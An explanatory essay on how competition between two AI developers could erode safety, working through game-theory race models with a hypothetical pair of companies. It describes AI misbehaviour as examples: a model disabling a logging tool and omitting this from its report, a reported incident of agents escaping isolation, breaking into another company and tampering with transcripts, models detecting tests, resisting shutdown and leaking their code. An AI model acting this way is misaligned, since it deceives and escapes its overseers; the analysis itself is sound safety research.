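# Two Rival Developers of Superhuman AI: How Competition Could Affect Safety

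## What a race between two developers is, and how it could make AI less safe

An AI race is a contest in which each developer gains by being first and can go faster by doing less for safety. The developers may be companies or countries. Their goal is superhuman AI, which outperforms the best people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Much of the literature calls systems roughly level with people artificial general intelligence (AGI) and systems far beyond them superintelligence. People who study such races fear several outcomes, including war, but loss of control is the fear that sets AI apart from earlier arms races. A developer in a hurry might build or deploy an AI that does not share human aims, and that AI might permanently take power from people.

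Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are both close to superhuman AI. Alder has a two-month lead, meaning that Birch will be able to do in March what Alder can do in January. In January, Alder finishes a new model and plans to use it for AI research inside the company before any customer sees it, which is called internal deployment. Testing goes well, except that in a handful of runs the model switched off a logging tool and left this out of its report. Some of Alder's engineers suspect a fault in the test, while others suspect that the model has goals nobody meant to give it. Finding out would take about three months, which is longer than Alder's lead.

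### Misalignment and takeover

A model is misaligned when its aims or habits differ from those its developer meant to give it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this can happen in reinforcement learning, a central training method. The model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. The reward only approximates what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain the reward.

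Training rewards a model for what it does, but its reasons remain largely unknown. A model that aims to help Alder's engineers and one that aims only at high scores may give the same answers throughout training, but they would differ in situations that training did not include. Tests ought to supply such situations, but Rendall and colleagues point out that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Alder therefore cannot settle its engineers' dispute by rerunning the same tests, even if the model passes.

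Misaligned behaviour already occurs on a modest scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests while isolated from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

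In an AI takeover, one or more misaligned AIs gain control that people cannot take back. This could happen without malice. More resources and a better chance of survival help with almost any aim, so a sufficiently capable system would have reason to resist being switched off, and people could be harmed as a by-product. The likelihood of a takeover is disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that the evidence hardly allows great confidence either that AI systems seeking power for their own aims are a large threat to humanity's survival or that they are no threat.

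### Why a lead of two months could matter so much

Being two months behind a rival may matter more in AI than in most industries, because AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues, also citing Anthropic, report that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

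In this argument, better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI. But progress also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these two effects with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady if it is 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

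If progress became ten times faster, the effect on Alder's two-month lead would depend largely on how well Alder could keep its discoveries to itself. If Birch had to retrace Alder's path on its own and stayed two months behind, those two months would contain twenty months of progress at today's pace. A gap that customers hardly notice now would become a gap between generations of model. If both companies instead advanced mostly on ideas that reached them both, through publications or departing staff, the gap in capability would stay the same, and Birch would cover it in six days.

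The acceleration may also not happen. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a single large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on these frictions mixed, and think the productivity gains so far are smaller than an intelligence explosion (years of advances within months or less) would require. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 study, found researchers divided on the possibility of such an explosion.

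Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, models the technology gap between a leading and a following economy. The gap, on a logarithmic scale, shrinks or grows by itself at a yearly rate that Sytsma varies between −0.30 and 0.50. Taken alone, the low figure halves the gap in about 28 months and the high one doubles it in about 17. The high figure assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. In one group of simulations the early lead fades, and in the other even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. This sometimes happens without an intelligence explosion, because wide use of the AI yields experience and income that support further advances. Sytsma assumes throughout that the AI works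 reliably and leaves out loss of control, so the model can help estimate how much a leader might gain but not how dangerous it would be to compete for that gain.

If Alder's directors think that two months might decide everything, they will compete to avoid losing those months, whether or not they are right.

### Three routes from rivalry to disaster

Most directly, a race could lead a developer to spend less time and money on safety before deployment. Testing and retraining take staff, computing power and weeks of work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 game theory paper, calls the progress a developer loses by doing this work an "alignment tax". In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argued that developers who follow rigorous procedures will be slower and risk losing out to those who do not, so competition pushes even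 companies that want to be careful to be less rigorous. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the rivals to cooperate on safety research. In the example, Alder cuts testing from eight weeks to three, and nobody ever sees the model switch off the logging tool.

The argument is weaker where speed and safety conflict less. Competition can favour safety work that also makes a product more dependable or helps to recruit good staff. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, relies on the recruitment effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

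A developer can also do the tests, see the warning and explain it away. Alder is in this position. Its evidence is ambiguous, but it knows that stopping for a three-month investigation would leave it a month behind Birch. Pressure to keep to the schedule favours an engineer who calls the switched-off log a fault in the test, and an engineer who disagrees has to prove it. Alder's directors may add that Birch is no more careful than they are, so stopping would only change which company creates the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues give a military example with invented numbers, in which leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman weapons and a 99% chance of losing a war without them. The leaders may rationally accept the 10% risk, even if losing control could mean human extinction. A decision like Alder's is the turning point of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025.

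Finally, a misaligned AI may gain from its developer's fear of the rival. The more Alder fears Birch, the more research it hands to the new model and the less time its staff have to check the results. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors. Anthropic describes a milder version in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds over generations, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A capable model could also exploit the fear in argument. Its advice that a pause would let Birch win might be true and still serve the model's goals. The rival can even give the AI a way to escape. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination.

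*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, argues that companies will face growing pressure to adopt AI, and governments will face a growing strategic need to develop it, simply because it proves effective. People could give up control piece by piece even if no AI system tried to seize it. The evidence for this last route is thinner than for the other two. It consists mostly of reasoning about systems that do not yet exist, with incidents like the one at OpenAI as a partial guide to how agents behave when oversight fails.

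### Why both may hurry when both would rather not

A runaway model at Alder would also harm Birch. This is a shared risk, meaning that one developer creates it and both suffer. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why the two developers may not slow down, even though the shared risk seems to give both a reason to do so.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also published by RAND, presents a simple model of two countries that applies equally well to two companies. Each side chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a careful pace and a fast one that neglects safety. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the loser *B*. Two sides moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a careful side facing a fast one wins only with probability *x*, less than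 one half. If at least one side goes fast, the added danger reduces both sides' payoffs by *c*.

The table gives each company's average result, with Alder's first. It leaves out Alder's lead for now and uses the illustrative values *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 1/4 and *c* = 1.

| | Birch careful | Birch fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Alder fast | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 7 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If Birch goes fast, Alder gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. The same holds for Birch, so both go fast and each gets 5, though each would get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting (here, going fast) whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither defected. Both going fast is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing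 only its own.

If the shared cost rises from 1 to 3, going fast against a careful rival yields 5, which is less than the 6 from joint care, so joint care also becomes a Nash equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. The dilemma holds when (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. The left-hand side is what a developer gains by hurrying alone, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. In the example it equals 2. Automated research, if it makes a lead decisive, increases *A* − *B* and makes the dilemma more likely. A stronger belief in the danger increases *c* and makes it less likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat the contest between states over superintelligence as a coordination game, which they call a "trust dilemma", where cooperation is in each side's interest if it can trust the other to hold back too.

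Even with the cost at 3, however, a company that expects its rival to hurry does better by hurrying too (3 against 1). Once Birch goes fast, Alder bears the shared cost whatever it does, so the cost cancels out of Alder's comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar cancellation in its model and concludes that fear of being beaten will dominate on both sides. This result assumes that a second hasty developer adds no danger of its own. If each hasty developer added a separate cost of 3, two fast companies would get 0 each, a careful one facing a fast one would get 1, and care would be the better choice in every case. Two badly tested models may well be more dangerous than one, so the cost may not cancel in practice.

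### Why two developers, and which two

A race needs at least two developers, and limiting it to two simplifies the analysis because each has only one rival to watch. Two-player races suit experiments for the same reason. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 behavioural study, always had two participants compete under the same rules and varied the private cost of taking risks.

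Among companies, the obvious pair is OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, Fortune (2026) described them as fierce competitors, both hurrying to go public that year. Anthropic had shortly before overtaken OpenAI with a valuation of $965 billion. Among countries, the pair is the United States and China. A government can regulate two companies on its own soil, but no higher authority governs two states. It is also doubtful how far the two countries are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread.

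The real field is larger than either pair. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, and Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. This makes restraint harder than the table suggests. If Alder and Birch agreed to stop for three months, a third company four months behind them would close most of the distance. Anthropic therefore holds that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The 2026 proposals for pacing, which means developing no faster than safety work advances, must also deal with this difficulty. Formal models must too, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 race model already allowed for more than two teams.

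## One-shot models: how much safety a developer gives up to win

In the RAND model, each company can choose only care or haste. In practice, a developer chooses how much safety to give up, and the amount may depend on how far ahead it is and how much it knows about its rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for any number of teams. In this one-shot model, each team sets its level of safety only once.

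Each team starts with a random capability *c*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team's payoff is 0. If the AI works, the team that built it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which runs from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

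Taking every precaution lowers a team's score by one point, so *μ* measures how large differences in capability can be relative to that loss. If *μ* is 1, the strongest possible team taking every precaution only ties with the weakest possible team taking none. If *μ* is 5, capability usually decides the race, and skipping precautions helps a team little.

Enmity is the harm a team suffers when a rival succeeds safely, divided by the harm it suffers in a disaster. Two companies that fear losing profits to each other but think a disaster could kill everyone should have an enmity close to 0. Enmity approaches 1 only if each thinks life under the other's AI would be about as bad as the disaster.

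### When each developer can see the other's capability

Suppose complete safety would delay Alder or Birch by three months, so that one point of score equals three months. Alder's two-month lead then equals two thirds of a point, and both companies know this.

Alder has a lead of Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. Birch can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets Alder win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Birch therefore lets Alder win as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. If Alder chooses a safety level above Δ/*e*, Birch gains by overtaking it. If Δ/*e* is greater than 1, Alder can be completely safe and still win.

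With an enmity of 1, Alder spends exactly its two-month lead on precautions, so its safety is two thirds and the chance of disaster is one third. With an enmity of 0.5, Δ/*e* is four thirds, so Alder can take the full three months, a month longer than its lead. Birch could still finish first by spending less than a month on safety, but its AI would then succeed at most one time in three. Birch does better by waiting for Alder's safe AI, which gives it a payoff of one half.

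The overall risk is the average risk across all possible leads, weighted by how likely each lead is. With two teams, smaller leads are more likely, and the average lead is *μ*/3. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(3*e*) when *μ* is no larger than *e*, and *e*/*μ* − *e*²/(3*μ*²) when *μ* is larger than *e*.

### When capabilities are hidden

If each company knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's, the more capable company ends up with the higher score in equilibrium, so a company wins with probability *x*/*μ*. If it reduces its safety by a small amount ε, it loses ε*x*/*μ* because the AI it would have built anyway is more dangerous, but it also wins slightly more often. Each extra win is worth *es*, the difference between winning with safety *s* and losing to an equally careful rival.

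Cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning more when the scores are closer together. If every team turns a fraction *k* of its capability into safety, the scores spread over a range of (1 − *k*)*μ*, and a cut of ε raises the chance of winning by ε/((1 − *k*)*μ*). The gain and loss from the cut balance when *k* is 1/(1 + *e*), so a team's safety is *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore choose less safety. The stronger of two teams wins, and its capability averages 2*μ*/3, so the probability of disaster is 1 − 2*μ*/(3(1 + *e*)) when *μ* is at most 1 + *e*. Above that, it is (1 + *e*)²/(3*μ*²).

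In the last case, neither team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Both teams choose the same level of safety, and each wins half the time. If one team reduces its safety by ε, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/2 but raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and each extra win is again worth *es*. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If that value exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

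The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams.

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

In every column, the risk is lowest when the teams do not know their capabilities. A team that does not know it is weak has no special reason to gamble, and since it expects to win half the time, it takes the dangers of its own AI seriously. Armstrong and colleagues call the danger of knowing more an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true knowledge. They write in their abstract that the danger increases with how much the teams know, but they acknowledge an exception in the body of the report. In the second column, with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 1, making capabilities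 public lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42.

Lower enmity increases safety much more when capabilities are public. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 then doubles the safety that a given lead can support, so a lead of half a point is enough for complete safety, and such leads occur in a quarter of races. When capabilities are private, the same change raises each team's safety by only a third, from *x*/2 to 2*x*/3, because scores bunch together. Stronger teams give up more of their advantage as they become more careful, so scores that had spread over half a point now spread over a third, and a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by more than before. This partly cancels the effect of lower enmity, and with *μ* at 1 no team is strong enough to be completely safe.

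As capability becomes more important (a higher *μ*), the order of safety changes again. With an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information when *μ* is below about 1.67 and more dangerous when it is above. Under private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means the other team is weak too, and the probability of this falls as 1/*μ*². Under public information, the danger comes from teams having similar capability, whether they are strong or weak, and the probability of that falls more slowly, as 1/*μ*.

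### When luck decides part of the race

In all these calculations the higher score wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager removed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which models two states developing a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)). They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches the 2013 model.

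In Alder's units, a tenth of a point is about nine days. A developer with that advantage wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. Decisiveness measures how surely the higher score wins, while enmity measures how much is at stake.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are private or unknown, more decisive races are always more dangerous, unless the risk is already zero. Cutting safety is tempting only if it is likely to change who wins. They also find that, with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and less dangerous below that. When two states can see that they are level and small differences settle the race, both cut safety deeply. Once luck plays a part, they have much less reason to do so, and both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own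 capability respond more slowly, because a weak one still cannot tell whether it is hopelessly behind.

This considerably weakens the 2013 warning about information. Even in the limit where the higher score always wins, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 0.49 at these settings whether information is private or public, so openness adds almost no risk there.

Adding luck also removes an odd result of the 2013 model. With an enmity of only 0.1 and *μ* at 1, the 2013 formulas still give a 39% risk of disaster when capabilities are private, compared with 10% when they are public. Without luck, the weakest teams almost never win, so they lose little by being careless. With *m* at 6, even the weakest possible team would win about 12% of the time against a randomly drawn rival that was equally careful, which is enough to make complete safety by both teams a Nash equilibrium.

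It is uncertain how decisive the race to superhuman AI will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when developers must search a wide space of ideas. If superhuman AI comes from running known methods on more computing power, the developer with more chips will probably win. If it needs a new idea, the developer that is behind might find it first. The developers' beliefs about decisiveness also matter, because they choose their level of safety before they know how decisive the race will be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the risk.

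They support their account of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built faster instead of giving up. By 1961, when it learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a country that wrongly believes it is behind may hurry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it shows that the United States built more missiles but not how much testing it gave up to build them.

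### Two developers or many

Adding teams usually raises the risk in the 2013 model. When no team knows any team's capability, each of *n* teams chooses a safety of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, two teams choose complete safety and the risk is 0, while five teams choose a safety of 0.4 and the risk is 0.6. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount in both races, but its own carelessness harms it only if it wins, and its chance of winning is one in two against one rival and one in five against four.

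When capabilities are public, adding teams brings the runner-up closer to the leader. The average gap between the best two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so when *μ* is 2, it shrinks from two thirds of a point with two teams to one third with five, and the risk rises from 0.42 to 0.67.

More teams do not always mean more risk. If nobody knows any team's capability and *μ* is at least *en*, all the teams are completely safe, and adding a team makes no difference until *en* exceeds *μ*. If capabilities are private and *μ* is large, more teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once *μ* exceeds about 3.8. At that point the risk with two teams is only about 5%, so these exceptions arise when the risk is already low.

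In the 2013 model, each new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines what happens when an industry's existing chips and researchers are divided among more companies. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total is divided among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

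Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained why in an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). As in the RAND model, a firm that holds back still suffers from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The 2013 model cannot produce this result, because in that model winning is never worse than the disaster.

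Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then put more into both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two developers more dangerous, even if it would make a race among ten safer.

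*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives numerical estimates for a race in which each laboratory keeps its own computing power as others join. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of that power to devote to capability research during a takeoff period. The period begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them.

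| Racing laboratories | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is assumed. Gan took its 18-month takeoff and 75% risk from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows follow from the model and show the direction and rough size of the change, but they are not forecasts of catastrophe. A common rule that set the best shared pace for the laboratories would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%, so even two racing laboratories move much faster and accept much more risk than they would if they chose jointly.

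In Gan's main version, the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. Each laboratory therefore counts only a share of the danger it adds, half with two laboratories and a third with three, and each new rival is another company to win customers from. If every laboratory instead brings its own full danger, adding more does not necessarily make each one race harder, and competitive pressure peaks at three. In the cases Gan calculates, total risk still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five.

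Two developers are therefore safer than many under most of the assumptions these researchers have tried. It is less clear whether regulators should push companies to merge. *Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that a merger might reduce racing by less than it first seems, because a combined American developer could still fear a Chinese one. The calculations above also leave out the danger that a sole developer might abuse its position.

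### How far the assumptions carry the results

The 2013 model uses one number for both a team's safety effort and the probability that its AI is safe, so each further step towards complete safety lowers the team's score by the same amount and removes the same amount of risk. If the first weeks of testing catch most problems, a short lead provides more protection than the formula Δ/*e* gives. But the model also assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by giving up one point of score. Nobody knows how to make superhuman AI perfectly safe, and if some risk remains however much effort developers put into safety, the zeros in the tables understate the risk.

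Every precaution in that model slows the team down. Gan allows safety work to take computing power from customers instead. When every laboratory must raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, three racing laboratories increase their research share from 50% to 75%. Risk falls from 75% to 54%, whereas a common rule on pace with the same safety share would reduce it to 4%. Safety work that doesn't slow developers still helps, but they use part of the protection to go faster.

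The 2013 model assumes that a losing team does no harm, which fits a race in which the first superhuman AI settles everything but fits badly if Birch's unfinished model could itself escape. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let overall safety be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Suppose the two count equally, the higher score always wins, enmity is 1, *μ* is 1, and neither side knows anyone's capabilities. Each side then chooses half as much safety as in the 2013 model, because cutting corners gains it just as much speed but adds only half as much danger. The risk rises from 0.50 to 0.75. With an enmity of 0.5, it rises from 0 to 0.25.

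That result depends on dividing a fixed amount of danger between the two developers. If the world is instead safe only when both AIs are safe, each developer's carelessness adds its full risk whoever wins. With an enmity of 0.5, a *μ* of 0.6 and no knowledge of capabilities, each side would then raise its safety from 0.6 to 0.9, and the total risk would fall from 0.40 to 0.19. With an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, neither would change its behaviour, and the total risk would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Danger from the loser's AI can therefore make developers more careful, but only if they also care what happens when they lose.

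The assumption that each developer chooses only once matters most for timing, because a developer that can wait may let its rival take the first risk and learn from the result. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, when being first brings a large advantage, or too late, when each hopes to learn from the other's trial. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, gives another reason for restraint. When hostility between the states is moderate, or the state that is behind has little capability, that state does not use the dangerous technology unless it catches up. People also respond to each other during a race, as participants did in the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race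 Experiment*.

The teams in a one-shot model also cannot make promises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm may gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because its competitors then slow down too. Gan's figures are less encouraging. If one of three laboratories slows to the jointly best pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what binding all three to the same pace would achieve.

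A promise to slow down is worth more if others can check it, and secrecy makes checking harder. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might guard their private knowledge when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, but that secrecy can interfere with building trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can keep changing their speed. According to Gan's summary, it finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

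Sharing discoveries goes further than revealing who is ahead. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them all together. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish.

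## Models of a race over time: when two self-interested firms slow down

Alder and Birch can change their speed at any time. Each can slow down this month, see what the other does and speed up again next month. Hurrying today may therefore make a rival hurry tomorrow, which gives each firm a reason for restraint that the one-shot models leave out.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published in September 2026, works out when that reason is strong enough. The two firms in the model care only about profit, and a disaster costs them only their future profits, so any restraint comes from self-interest. Firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would slow down more readily.

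### Three levels of danger

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of public institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g*, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard rate), and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means moving at speed *g* to keep capability at the threshold.

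A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate, β. Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and that both firms discount future profits at rate *r* = 3. Suppose also that the hazard does not depend on how far above the threshold the leader is. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β = 1. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, but there is no hazard.

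A stream of profit that grows steadily is worth its current level divided by (discount rate − growth rate + hazard). Pacing together is therefore worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth 1/(2 + hazard). The table also covers a leader that is on the threshold and 0.05 units of capability ahead. The leader can race at once, which has the value shown in the "both race" column, or pace until its rival catches up.

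| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader waits, then both pace | Leader waits, then both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.383 | 0.408 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.361 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.383 | 0.318 |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms do better by racing. Going from pacing to racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 to the growth rate of their profits, which is more than the hazard subtracts. Either firm can secure the racing payoff on its own. If it starts level with its rival and goes at full speed, the rival can never overtake it, and so can neither increase the hazard nor push the firm's profits below what joint racing would give. An agreement to pace forever therefore cannot hold when it is worth less than racing.

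Each firm gets the outcome it prefers here, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. But a hazard of 0.3 means a 26% chance of disaster in every unit of time, and in a permanent race disaster is certain eventually. People who would suffer from it but not share in the profits have no say. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent racing is the only possible outcome if firms discount the future more steeply than in this example. Otherwise, their result rules out permanent pacing but not every mixture of fast and slow periods.

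At 0.7, both firms would rather pace, but the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Racing at once is worth 0.370 to the leader. Waiting is worth 0.383 if the rival then paces too, but only 0.361 if the rival races regardless. Pacing and racing are therefore both equilibria, as in the coordination game in the first section, and the firms can end up in the worse one because each expects the other to race.

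At 1.2, the leader does better by waiting in either case. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader that stays on the threshold removes the danger while it is ahead. Waiting costs it (1 − *g*)α = 1 in profit growth. The rival's effect β does not enter the calculation, because the rival races whatever the leader does. When the hazard is above this second cutoff, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race in all circumstances, because whichever firm got ahead would want to slow down.

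The cutoffs, 0.5 and 1, both fall when safety work advances faster, because pacing then reduces growth by less. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3 would then allow pacing, and one of 0.7 would rule out a plan to race regardless. With a constant hazard, the firms' patience does not affect the cutoffs. If the hazard grows as the leader moves further above the threshold, more patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later stages.

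### A long lead and a late start

In the 2013 race model, a longer lead allowed a team to take more precautions, but in this model it can have the opposite effect. A follower below the threshold can race without creating danger, so a leader that paces will lose its lead. With a hazard of 0.7, the leader in the example paces only if its lead is less than about 0.1 units of capability, even when it is sure that its rival will pace after catching up. With a longer lead, it prefers to race and stay ahead. If the hazard is above the second cutoff, it paces however long its lead is.

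Pacing also becomes harder once the firms have passed the threshold. In this model, existing capability remains dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up, so two level firms must give up growth and still bear the risk while they wait. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, under the strategies that support pacing, they pause only if they are within about 0.035 units of the threshold, a distance that safety work covers in 0.07 units of time. Further out, they race forever. Even at a hazard of 1.2, the limit is only about 0.09 units. The constant hazard contributes to this result, because a firm far above the threshold is no more likely to cause a disaster than a firm just above it.

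Within these limits, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one departs from the plan. The threat is credible when the hazard is between the cutoffs, because racing is then each firm's best response to a rival that races. If the firms are patient enough, they may earn even more by taking turns at risky development than by both pacing. Self-interested cooperation can therefore increase profits without keeping either firm on the safe path.

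### When a rival's newest model is hidden

If Birch does not see a burst of speed at Alder, it cannot respond. Companies can use new systems internally before releasing them, so what outsiders observe lags behind what a company has. Fudenberg and Koh represent this lag as a fixed delay *L* between building a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it.

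If Alder starts to race while Birch paces, Birch finds out after *L* units of time and then races too. By then Alder has gained (1 − *g*)*L* units of capability on Birch, a lead that it keeps. With a hazard of 0.7 and the other values from the example, the paper's formula for the value of cheating becomes approximately

0.455 − 0.084 × exp(−2.2*L*).

With no delay, this equals 0.370, the value of racing together, and it rises as the delay gets longer. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.197, so the firms keep pacing only if cheating is detected within about 0.2 units of time. At that point, Alder's lead raises its profits by about 10% for as long as the race lasts.

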